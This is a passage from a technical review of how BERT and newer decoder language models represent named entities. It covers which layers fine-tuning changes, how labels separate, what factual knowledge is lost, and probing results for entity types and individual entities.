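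The test should include individual occurrences as well as averages, since an NER system has to label each occurrence, and it should ignore neighbours that are the same word. The main word lists should contain only single-token names and countries of similar frequency, with split names and ambiguous words such as "Jordan" in separate lists. It would also help to report separate results for names that never appear in the CoNLL-2003 training set. If only names from the training set moved towards their category, the model would probably have memorised their labels.

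Because CoNLL-2003 has no separate label for countries, NER training could make countries easier to distinguish from people but harder to distinguish from cities. Sevastjanova and colleagues' plots could not have shown the second change because their word lists contained no cities, so it would be useful to add some.

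## Which layers does fine-tuning change, and what is lost?

Fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers most, although some tasks alter the middle layers too. In one model trained for NER, most of the change was at layer 8 and above. The representations of words with different labels tend to move apart. Information the labels don't require, such as which exact word was used, can become harder to recover from the last layers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks other than NER, but we can infer what probably happens to names from the mathematics of training.

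### Why labels regroup the vectors

An NER model has a vector of learned weights, w(c), for each label c. It compares these weights with a word's last-layer vector h to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

score of label c = w(c) · h

p(c) = softmax over labels of the scores

Training reduces the loss, −log p for the correct label. If the score of label c rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of p(c) − t(c), where t(c) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score in turn changes with h at a rate of w(c). Multiplying the two rates and adding over the labels gives the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

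gradient at h = sum over labels c of (p(c) − t(c)) × w(c)

A step in the opposite direction moves h towards the weights of the correct label and away from the weights of each wrong label, in proportion to the probability that the model gave that wrong label.

Suppose that there are only two labels, PER with weights (1, 0) and LOC with weights (0, 1), and that "Kenya" has the vector (0.6, 0.4). Its scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model gives PER a probability of 0.55 and LOC a probability of 0.45. The correct label is LOC. With a step of size 1,

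gradient = (0.55 − 0) × (1, 0) + (0.45 − 1) × (0, 1) = (0.55, −0.55)

new vector = (0.6, 0.4) − (0.55, −0.55) = (0.05, 0.95)

The probability of LOC rises from 0.45 to 0.71. The same calculation for a city and a person gives:

| Word | Correct label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | LOC | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Nairobi | LOC | (0.20, 0.60) | (−0.20, 1.00) |
| Maria | PER | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.00) |

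Before the step, Kenya's nearest neighbour is Maria, at a distance of 0.14, and Nairobi is 0.45 away. Afterwards, Nairobi is 0.26 away and Maria 1.34. The model was more wrong about Kenya than about Nairobi, so Kenya moved further and the two places drew together. The steps shrink as the predictions improve. Once LOC has a probability of 0.99, a step changes each number by only 0.01.

Real training can't move a word's vector directly. It changes the model's weights, and all words share those. Suppose that the last calculation before the classifier is simply h = W x, where x is the incoming vector and W is a matrix of weights. If training adjusts W for one word, using its gradient g and a step size η, the vector of any other word, with incoming vector x′, moves too:

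change in the other word's vector = −η × (x · x′) × g

Fine-tuning on an example about Kenya also moves the vector for "Tanzania" towards the location label (LOC) if the two words have similar incoming vectors, even if Tanzania never appears in the training data. It may also move "Jordan" the basketball player towards LOC until other examples correct the error. The label weights change as well, so the model can reduce its loss somewhat without changing the word vectors.

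Fine-tuning for NER should move words with the same label closer together. Countries and cities share the location label, so they may partly merge. But if they differ in a direction that no label's weights use, the gradient has no component in that direction, so training doesn't push the model to remove the difference. The difference may still matter less for nearest neighbours, because BERT rescales every vector at the end of each layer. If the differences between labels grow, the other differences will account for a smaller share of the distance between words.

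### How far down the changes reach

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, 2020) fine-tuned uncased BERT-base on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it marks the answer to a question in a passage. In dependency parsing, it identifies the grammatical links between words. The researchers compared each layer before and after fine-tuning, using the correlation of cosine similarities that He and colleagues used for adapters. They also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning to find out how many layers had to change for the model to perform well.

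| Task | Where the similarities depart from BERT's | Effect of freezing lower layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly at the top; the correlation is still 0.84 at layer 11 | Little loss unless the freezing includes the last two layers |
| SQuAD | After layer 7 | Clear loss with three or fewer layers free to change |
| Parsing | From layer 4 or 5 | Loss begins earliest |

The correlations alone would exaggerate the contrast between lower and upper layers. A change to layer 3 affects the input to every later layer, so the differences would probably accumulate with depth even if training altered all the layers equally. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that raw cosines in the upper layers depend heavily on a few outlier dimensions. The freezing experiment avoids both problems, and its results agree with the correlations. It shows that changing only the upper layers is enough for MNLI and SQuAD,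 although the lower layers may still change when they aren't frozen.

Fine-tuning also had a larger effect on text like the training data. The MNLI and SQuAD models processed examples from their own datasets quite differently from the original BERT, but their vectors for Wikipedia sentences stayed much closer to BERT's. Based on the equation for shared weights, this may be because a word in unfamiliar text can have an incoming vector unlike those in the training examples. Sevastjanova and colleagues tested their news-trained NER adapter on business reviews, so NER training may have changed the vectors for names in news text more than their plots show.

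Information about entity types survived fine-tuning on all three tasks. A probe given the exact span of each name, as in Tenney and colleagues' work, had an F1 score of 96.19 on the original BERT, 95.85 after MNLI, 95.23 after SQuAD and 95.57 after parsing. Repeated fine-tuning runs typically differed by about 0.7 points, so these losses are barely distinguishable from noise. By comparison, using only the layer 0 vectors lowered the score by 6.56 points. Merchant and colleagues found similarly small losses for most other linguistic properties, and fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for identifying phrase types by 4.35 points.

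Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing 34 word classes. After fine-tuning, the top layers became more specific to the new task, the lower layers remained more transferable, and the model kept most of what it had learned in its original training.

### Labels move apart

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) gives good support to the prediction that labels should separate. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on five tasks: labelling parts of speech, labelling grammatical links, two ways of classifying the meaning of prepositions, and sorting questions into 50 types.

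Their method groups the vectors into clusters that each contain only one label and whose convex hulls don't overlap. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. If there is one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate all the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, at least one label occupies several separate regions.

For the question types, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters in BERT-base's last layer from 162 to 51, almost one per label, and raised a probe's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4%. The change was largest in the smallest model, which has two layers and 128 numbers per vector. Its clusters for parts of speech fell from 3,936 to 20.

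In BERT-base, the other four tasks already had one cluster per label before fine-tuning. This is less impressive than it may sound, because flat boundaries can separate groups fairly easily in 768 dimensions. For these tasks, Zhou and Srikumar measured the widest empty band that would fit between two clusters:

distance between labels = width of the widest band, with flat parallel sides, that separates them

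They found that the distance from each label to the nearest other label increased overall during training, though for some labels it fell temporarily. The clusters moved by different amounts and in different directions, so training did more than enlarge the whole space. Their relative positions still stayed largely the same. If NER training works similarly, people and locations should end up further apart without the rest of the arrangement changing completely.

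The gap between labels can widen without words that share a label moving closer together. Countries and cities, for example, could both move away from people without moving closer to each other. The fall from 162 clusters to 51 is better evidence of consolidation, since separate regions with the same label must have merged, but those labels were types of question rather than categories of word.

Fine-tuning also made the arrangement of new examples less like that of the training examples. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels in the training set and in the test set, then correlated the two lists. In BERT-small, a four-layer model, fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72 for parts of speech and from 0.82 to 0.44 for the functions of prepositions. Accuracy on the preposition task fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.1%, the only drop in accuracy in the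 study. A test of NER training that used only names from the training set might therefore overstate how well the model arranges names in general.

### Merging and splitting during training

*TopoAlign*, a more recent study from May 2026, used the same collection of annotated prepositions. It examines BERT-base after fine-tuning on 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, with 57 labels for their role in the sentence, such as time or location. It compares layers 3, 7 and 12, and also compares the last layer after two and six passes through the training data.

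They summarised each set of vectors as a network. To build it, they sorted the vectors by length into 50 overlapping ranges, clustered the vectors within each range, and linked any clusters that shared a word occurrence. A component is a connected part of the network.

Layer 3 had single-word groups. By layer 7, most components had one main label, although many labels still spanned several components. By layer 12, the components had merged into fewer, larger groups. Words with the same label therefore seem to come together mostly in the upper half of the model, which fits with where Merchant and colleagues found the largest changes.

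As fine-tuning continued, some components merged and others split. After two passes, "since", "as" and "after" formed one component and "for" another, but after six passes all four words were together. This is the closest parallel to countries merging with cities, because different words with the same label drew together. Over the same period, one component that mixed two roles of "like" separated into two, and accuracy on those examples rose from 64.5% to 100%. But a shared label evidently doesn't guarantee that words will merge, since a group with the single label "Identity" broke into three parts, one for "as" and two for "of". The researchers suggest that this split may be a sign of overfitting.

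The findings come from visual inspection of selected components. The layer comparison didn't include the original BERT, so some of the difference between layers 7 and 12 may have existed before fine-tuning. Prepositions are also an unusual test case because there are few of them and each has many roles, whereas there are many names and most belong to one type. NER training may therefore do less to separate occurrences of the same word and more to group different words together.

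### Clusters form around the new labels

Durrani and colleagues looked for changes by clustering instead of probing. Before and after fine-tuning, they counted how many clusters in each layer of cased BERT-base matched known categories.

In the original BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. Training the model to label parts of speech raised this to about 84% in the upper layers. Training it instead on the sentiment of film reviews lowered the share to less than 5% in the top layers, while the lower layers kept most of their grammatical clusters.

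The rise to 84% shows that fewer clusters mixed words with different labels, but words with the same label could still have formed many separate groups, such as nouns divided by topic. With 600 clusters per layer and only a few dozen parts of speech, many clusters must have matched the same part of speech. A similar experiment with NER would probably produce many clusters made up only of people or only of locations, but that would not show that countries had merged with cities.

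After sentiment training, the share of clusters that matched semantic tags, which include a tag for persons, fell from 23.5% to 17.0% over all layers. In the top layers, many clusters consisted of words from only positive or only negative sentences. An occurrence of "Germany" in a favourable review might then be closer to other words from favourable reviews than to "France" in an unfavourable one. When the researchers added words from the five most effective negative clusters in layer 12 to the start of positive sentences, one word at a time, the model's prediction changed to negative 43.4% of the time on average.

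A model may still encode grammar after its grammatical clusters disappear. Durrani and colleagues found the same decline after training on MNLI, yet a probe for parts of speech lost only 0.17 points in Merchant and colleagues' MNLI model. The probe may have used information from lower layers. But a probe can also detect a category that no longer determines which words are close together, as in the invented example of Pierre and France. For names, neighbour purity could therefore fall after training on an unrelated task even if a probe worked as well as before.

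The researchers also matched clusters in the fine-tuned sentiment model with clusters in the original BERT. The overlap was highest in the lower layers and disappeared towards the top. Even at layer 0, only 52% of the clusters matched. Durrani and colleagues took the incomplete matches in the lower layers as a sign that every layer changes substantially. Unstable clustering could also explain them. Each merge affects all later ones, so a slight change to the vectors can produce different clusters, and a match required 95% of the words to be the same. Comparing two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds would help separate these explanations.

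### Which parts of a vector improve after NER training

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, studied a version of the uncased BERT-base fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003. Because each step in a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, they could write a word's vector as a sum:

vector = input part + attention part + feed-forward part + bias part

The input part comes from the layer 0 vector. The attention and feed-forward parts collect the outputs of those steps over all the layers, and the bias part collects constants that the model adds along the way. Rescaling at each layer changes the size of the parts but still leaves a sum. To measure how much one part t contributes to the complete vector e, the researchers calculated

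share of t = (e · t) / (e · e)

The four shares add up to 100%. In the last layer of the original BERT, the input part's share averages only 4.5%.

They then compared the shares in the NER model with those in the original model. The two agreed well in the lower layers and less well from about layer 8 upwards, with the attention part changing most. This is fairly direct evidence of where NER training changes the model, although it covers only one NER model. Shares also miss some changes, because a part can point in a new direction and still make up the same proportion of the vector. The choice of measure clearly matters, since a SQuAD model in the same study showed substantial changes to the attention part at layer 1, whereas Merchant and colleagues' SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7.

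To find out which parts had become more useful, Mickus and colleagues trained probes on WNUT 2016, a different NER dataset made up of tweets. The table shows macro-F1, in percent, averaged over five runs. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, however rare.

| Part of the vector | Original BERT | NER model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 13.3 | 12.8 | −0.4 |
| Attention | 32.9 | 39.3 | +6.4 |
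| Feed-forward | 30.8 | 38.7 | +7.9 |
| Bias | 5.1 | 10.0 | +4.9 |
| Complete vector | 32.3 | 38.5 | +6.2 |

Training on news made names easier to classify even in tweets, so the model had learned more than the labels of particular news stories. The input part didn't improve, which makes sense because it hasn't been processed by the twelve layers and contains no information from the surrounding words.

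Some of the improvement from NER training probably came from learning which categories particular words usually belong to, as well as from better use of context. The feed-forward step handles each word separately, so it could learn that "Kenya" is usually a location. The attention part also includes information that a word passes to itself, as well as information from its context. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, BERT-large did well with the word alone, which suggests that such associations contributed.

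In both models, probes trained on the attention part alone scored at least as well as those trained on the complete vector, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The rest of the vector may add little information about names beyond what the attention part contains. Probes trained on different parts agreed in their predictions more often in the NER model than in the other model, except those trained only on the input or bias part. NER training therefore seems to have made the same information about types available in both the attention and feed-forward parts.

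### Words and facts that become harder to recover

NER labels give only the type of a name. If BERT confuses Germany with France, its original training penalises the error, but NER training doesn't, because both are locations. One might therefore expect fine-tuning to weaken both the distinctions between countries and the facts associated with each one.

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, tested factual knowledge using sentences with a hidden word, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". BERT's usual prediction step works only with the last layer, so they trained a new one for every layer on Wikipedia text, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then counted how often the correct word ranked first.

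In the original BERT, relational facts emerged late, with rapid growth after layer 8. But the last layer didn't have them all. For "Rocky Balboa was born in", layer 10 gave the correct answer, Philadelphia, while the last layer ranked it 26th. On the largest set of facts about named relations, which covers 41 relations such as capitals and official languages, these were the percentages correct:

| Model | Last layer | Any layer |
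|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 29 | 34 |
| Ranking search results | 23 | 29 |
| More hidden-word training on SQuAD text | 15 | 23 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD 2) | 10 | 19 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD 1) | 6 | 15 |

Every form of fine-tuning reduced the score, but by very different amounts. A change of task can't explain all of the loss, because the model that continued to predict hidden words also got worse. Learning from new text may have displaced some of the old facts. The fine-tuned models compared over all layers performed about equally well up to layer 6, so most of the loss was in the upper half of the layers.

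The published scores for total facts don't include the NER model, but two other results do. An extended version of *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) reported the share of the 41 relations for which a middle layer did better than the last one. The share was 7% for the original BERT (about 3 relations), 26% for the NER model (about 11) and highest, at 43%, for a model trained on SQuAD 1. The last layer of the NER model therefore seems to have lost some facts that were still available in lower layers. However, this is a count of relations and doesn't measure how many facts the whole model lost.

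The NER model was also the worst of the seven models at predicting hidden words. Its average loss was 3.76, compared with 2.12 for the original BERT and 2.93 for the SQuAD 1 model. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to choosing among about 43 equally likely words for the NER model, 8 for the original BERT and 19 for the SQuAD 1 model. The researchers had retrained the NER model's prediction step, so an outdated step can't explain the high loss. The high loss fits the idea that NER training replaces information about the exact word with information about its type.

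However, the 2020 paper describes the NER model as cased, while the original BERT in the comparison was uncased. This changes the prediction task, so some of the difference in loss may come from casing rather than from fine-tuning for NER. A fair test would compare each NER model with the version of BERT it started from.

Fine-tuning can add facts as well as remove them. Wallat and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten if the original BERT could answer correctly at some layer but the fine-tuned model could not at any layer, and as learned in the opposite case. On the same set of 41 relations, the SQuAD 1 model forgot 63% of the facts the original BERT had answered correctly and learned new facts amounting to 11%. Further hidden-word training on the same text led to 21% forgotten and 19% learned, so the type of training had a large effect. A forgotten fact may still leave a trace in the vectors,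 because the test counted only the top-ranked word.

### Using names without clearly identifying them

A model can also rely on names that a probe has trouble finding. In *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022) assembled RefNews-12, a set of 106,167 articles on 12 topics, such as homicide, referendums and sports transfers. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, to identify an article's topic, starting some models from DistilBERT's pretrained weights and others from random weights.

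The researchers trained probes to recognise CoNLL-2003 names at each layer. In the fine-tuned models, F1 ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.9, so names were still easy to identify. In the models that began with random weights, it was only about 0.2 or less. The researchers then replaced the names in the articles and measured how often each kind of model still chose the correct topic:

| Change to the articles | Random start | Fine-tuned |
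|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Random tokens in place of names | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| Other names, of any type | 70.4% | 76.0% |
| Other names of the same type | 70.5% | 75.4% |

Both kinds of model did worse with the wrong names than with random tokens, even though the sentences with wrong names were more natural. Separately trained copies of a model also agreed more with one another when the replacements were names, so unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the errors. The models evidently used the names as clues to the topic.

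This makes sense even if the model can't recognise names as names. A footballer's name can become a clue to sports transfers in the same way as "goal" or "striker", and representing it as a name doesn't help the model. Replacing a person's name with another person's did about as much harm as replacing it with a place name, so the type of name wasn't the main clue.

The finding about unidentified names applies only to the models that started from random weights. The fine-tuned models both used the names and represented them clearly, so the finding doesn't show that fine-tuning made BERT lose its categories. But it does make probe results harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT may not use a property that a probe can read, and Schouten and colleagues found that a model may still use names when the probe score for them is low.

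## Do newer and larger language models show the same pattern?

Newer models follow BERT's pattern only in part. As in BERT, the type of a name is often clearest a little past the middle of the model and harder to find in the last layers. But it can be clear after a single layer whether a word belongs to a name, and within the first quarter of the layers which of several people or things with the same name is meant. Nearly all this evidence comes from decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next word. The models studied are open and have at most 15 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

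### Reading from left to right

A decoder's attention works like BERT's, except that each word can attend only to itself and the words before it. The vectors for "Jordan" in "Jordan signed the treaty" and "Jordan missed the free throw" are therefore identical at every layer of a decoder, but not in BERT. A probe on the decoder's vector can't distinguish the country from the basketball player, regardless of the model's size.

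Popovič and Färber's (2024) classifier for GPT-2 XL, described in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, labelled "Harry Potter" as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title", but as a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter". Similarly, "New York" looks like a place until the next words, "Film Festival", show that the name refers to an event. Researchers therefore usually take the vector of a name's last token, since only that one can reflect the whole name.

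For a name in several pieces, the model has to bring the earlier pieces together at the last one. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how Llama-2-7B does this, using ordinary words that have their own token but were split in two for the experiment. When "poor" was split into "po" and "or", the last piece had nearly the same vector as the whole word (a cosine of 0.91 near the top of the model). When "error" was split into "err" and "or", the match was weak (0.48). Busigin and Pinter then copied the output of one attention step at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, copying it at the model's second layer moved the result 53% of the way towards the word from the successful run.

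For pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece. In twelve models, most of this happened within the first 6–30% of the layers. The method needs a whole-word vector for comparison, so it can't cover rare names that have no token of their own.

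Models don't always combine a word's pieces into a representation of the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the full word can usually be identified from the vector of its last piece after three to five layers, but that this never happens for 23% of words split into several pieces. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested names from CoNLL-2003. They gave a model only the vector of a name's last piece, plus a learned prompt, and had it write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and vectors from middle layers worked best. Phi-2 reached 93% when it also had the original sentence to copy from. How often a name occurred in training text mattered more than its number of pieces.

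The wrong outputs typically resembled the right name in meaning, so a vector may lose a name's exact spelling but still preserve its category. The result also seems specific to names. When the researchers replaced the names with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them from the last vector.

### A different job at the top

BERT's last layer predicts the word at its own position, whereas a decoder's last layer predicts the next word. A decoder's final vector for "Jordan" should therefore mostly reflect likely continuations, such as "signed" or "is". In a report about a treaty, similar words follow the names of presidents and countries, so the final vectors for these names could be close even if the middle layers separate them well.

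Information about the current word does tend to fade in later layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, linear probes identified a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers of 19 English-language models, and less accurately in later ones. The decline was steepest in the encoders, including BERT, and smallest in decoders with over 5 billion parameters. Probes identified grammatical endings with about 90–100% accuracy in all layers.

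The probes for base forms had a selectivity close to zero, so they were probably recognising individual words without finding anything that "walk" and "walked" share. The result still suggests that recalling a familiar name's label becomes harder with depth. There were also far more possible base forms than endings, which may explain part of the difference.

### Is it a name?

A researcher can ask three separate questions about "Georgia" in a sentence: whether it is a name, what type of name it is, and whether it means the country or the US state. CoNLL-2003 labels both Georgias as locations, so a model could represent the type perfectly and still confuse the two places.

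Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, studied only whether a stretch of text is a name. Their detector reads the vectors from one layer of a frozen model and calculates how well two tokens i and j match:

match(i, j) = cosine between (A × vector of i) and (B × vector of j)

A and B are learned matrices. The detector scores a stretch of text by combining the match between its first and last tokens, the highest and lowest matches between its later tokens and the last one, a score for the last token, and a score for the token after the stretch. The score for that next token gives the detector one word of later context, which a decoder's vector for the name lacks.

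The detector has fewer than 300,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on text that GPT-3.5 had labelled, then tested it on 13 NER datasets without further training. Using Llama-3.2-1B, it found 93% of the labelled names overall. The rate on individual datasets ranged from 42%, on one with unusual labelling rules, to 99%. Only 23% of its proposals matched a label, because the datasets leave many entities unmarked. GPT-4.1-mini judged the proposals on two of the datasets and accepted about 93%, and a correction based on human judgements lowered this to 89%.

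That precision figure depends on a broad idea of an entity, which can include concepts such as "philosopher". Agreement between the human and machine judges was also only modest (kappa of 0.36).

The detector performed almost as well after the first of the model's 16 layers as after its best layer, and noticeably worse after the last. It came close to its best performance earlier than Liu and colleagues' probe did in BERT, where scores for names kept rising until layer 9. But their probe also had to identify the type of name, using one word's vector at a time. Capital letters and common word combinations may be enough to find most names. Without a score for the input vectors, it is hard to know how much the first layer contributed.

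### Which type is it?

In a forerunner of this work, Popovič and Färber trained classifiers with a hidden layer on the frozen vectors of seven decoders, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Given the correct boundaries of a name, a classifier could identify its type from the vector of its last token, with an F1 score of 94–96% on CoNLL-2003 and 92–93% on OntoNotes. A second classifier found the boundaries from attention weights. The complete system reached 85% on CoNLL-2003 with GPT-2 XL, well below the 92.4% of a fine-tuned BERT-base.

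Early layers were worse for identifying entity types. For CoNLL-2003, the best layer was between 43% and 75% of the way up the model. For OntoNotes, it was between 53% and 67%, except in the smallest GPT-2, where it was the last layer.

Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *NER Retriever*, measured whether names of the same type are close together, without training a classifier. They took 20 sentences for each of 20 narrow types from a dataset called Few-NERD, and calculated the cosine between the names' last-token vectors. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random pair of the same type has a higher cosine than a random pair of different types, so 0.5 is chance. They repeated this for 13 parts of each of the 32 blocks (layers) in Llama 3.1 8B, or 416 kinds of vector in all, and also tested three other models:

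| Model | Best vectors | Block | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention values | 17 | 0.78 |
| T5 11B, encoder half | Normalised input | 14 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Attention keys | 9 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 | Attention values | 6 | 0.56 |

In Llama, the middle and fairly late blocks did best, and the top blocks did poorly. A token's value vector is what it contributes when other tokens attend to it, so the type of a name may be especially clear in what the model passes on to later words.

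Another explanation is that Llama normalises its vectors before calculating the values, and multiplying by a learned matrix can then shrink outlier dimensions. If a few such dimensions dominate the raw cosines, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in older models, the main vectors would look worse than they are. The low scores for Mistral and Gemma could have the same cause, and scores so close to chance are weak evidence of which block is best. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also found an advantage for normalised vectors. In Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, normalised vectors from intermediate layers beat the last layer on general text tasks, and a layer about 60% of the way up was a good choice.

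The AUC of 0.78 and the F1 of 96% come from very different tests and can't be compared directly. Few-NERD separates politicians and actors into different types, whereas CoNLL-2003 labels both as persons. A trained classifier can also use small differences that have little effect on cosine similarity. When Shachar and colleagues trained a small network to bring names of the same type together, politicians, artists and actors formed separate but adjacent groups on a UMAP plot, though that arrangement is partly a product of the training.

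### Which individual is it?

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mentions of the same person, place or organisation cluster together. The researchers used about 160,000 sentences with GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Because these models process each word using only the words before it, the researchers gave them each sentence twice and took the name's vector from the second copy, where all the words in the first were available as context.

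For each individual, they formed a cluster around the average of its vectors and calculated two quantities:

purity = share of the cluster's vectors that belong to the individual

inverse purity = share of the individual's vectors that are in the cluster

F1 combines the two. The researchers also measured how ambiguous each name was, where p is the share of its mentions that refer to a given individual:

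ambiguity = −(sum over individuals of p × log p)

If "Georgia" means the country in half of its mentions and the state in the other half, its ambiguity is 0.69. With a 90–10 split, it is 0.33. The overall score was the area under the curve of F1 plotted against ambiguity, so it isn't comparable with Shachar and colleagues' AUC.

The models scored 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 for individuals with several names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. The two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 and were clearly separate by layer 8. The models still had difficulty with very different names for the same thing, such as "Taugrés" for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, where the F1 was only 0.5.

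Clustering scores and linear probe performance peaked about a fifth of the way through the models' layers, and the clusters became less distinct in later layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with distinguishing individuals.

The information was also compact, since reducing Llama-2 7B's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 20 lowered F1 by only about 3%, to 0.90. The reduction was necessary because even random vectors scored almost perfectly with thousands of dimensions. It used linear discriminant analysis, which chooses the directions that best separate the labelled individuals. Like a probe's results, the scores therefore show that the individuals can be separated, but not that they are nearest neighbours in the original vectors.

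The separation was only weakly linked to the model's behaviour. When the researchers inserted a name's vector into a question asking which of two entities the name referred to, Llama-2 13B answered correctly up to 74% of the time, with early layers working best. It was slightly more accurate for individuals with more distinct clusters, with a correlation of 0.18.

These studies don't show that a model identifies which Georgia a sentence refers to before it identifies Georgia as a place, which would be a surprising order. They used different models and measures, and repeating the sentence may have made the specific entity easier to identify at an early layer.

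### Neurons tied to one entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to one entity. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the expanded vector inside the feed-forward step, not in the word vector itself. The researchers used phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured each neuron's activation at the end of the name, relative to its usual level. They ranked the neurons by

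stability = (average activation)² / (standard deviation of activation)

A neuron with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, but only 12 if the standard deviation is 3. The ranking therefore favours neurons that respond strongly regardless of what the phrase asks about.

For 99% of 200 popular entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues then reversed the sign of each neuron's activation and increased its magnitude. Doing this to the Obama neuron reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test of selectivity, including 26 of 48 for people and 56 of 82 for locations.

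The opposite experiment replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and switched on one neuron. The researchers used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. The model answered 63.3% correctly when they switched on that entity's own neuron, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with the average vector alone. Unlike a probe score, this result shows an effect on the model's answers. But the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity, which probably raised the score. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other model families.

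The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of the name, and the Paris neuron to the city's name in other languages. Yona and colleagues concluded that such neurons represent an entity rather than a particular string of letters. But in the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, so some neurons may instead respond to a distinctive word wherever it appears. The list also includes "Jordan" as a location, but its neuron failed the selectivity test.

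### How much geography do static vectors already supply?

Static word vectors are a useful check on claims that a model has learned something about the world, because no network processes the name in context. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this check to the finding about Llama-2 and the locations of places that Garg re-examined using spelling. The data also included historical figures and their years of death. Barenholtz trained the same kind of linear probe on each set of vectors. These are the shares of variance explained for 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures:

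| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Median error (km) | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in a name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words and links around mentions of it. These vectors explained as much variance in location as Pythia and as much in year of death as Llama-2, but their median error for location was twice Pythia's. They had an advantage because each vector belongs to a known entity, while the language models had to identify the entity from its name.

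Most of the language models' lead over averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country. Getting the country right can produce a very high score by itself. Suppose two countries with equal numbers of places are centered 40 degrees of longitude apart, and the places within each have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A probe that predicts only each country's average longitude explains 20² / (20² + 2²), or 99%, of the variance. In the real data, predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country explained 96–97% of the variance, more than Llama-2 did. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude.

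Barenholtz then removed everything in Llama-2's vectors that could linearly predict the country. The explained variance fell from 0.88 to about 0.01, but a new probe could still order places within countries moderately well (correlations of 0.55 and 0.53). In another test, a probe trained on four continents predicted locations on the fifth worse than guessing the average, whichever vectors it used.

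A probe's success at predicting coordinates may therefore depend largely on a place's country, a category that a model can learn from the words around the place's name. That weakens the case for an internal map but doesn't rule one out, since Llama-2 was more precise than any of the static vectors. Interventions that change a model's behaviour would be better evidence, but Barenholtz didn't test those. The case is weaker still for BERT, because Barenholtz cites a 2021 study in which BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec did.

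### Are decoders better at entity types?

The *ToMMeR* study allows a fairly direct comparison with BERT. The researchers adapted their detector to each dataset and added a classifier for the type of name, while the language models stayed frozen. These are the F1 scores:

| Frozen model | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | MultiNERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.0 | 82.1 | 90.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.3 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
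| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.8 | 80.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.8 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
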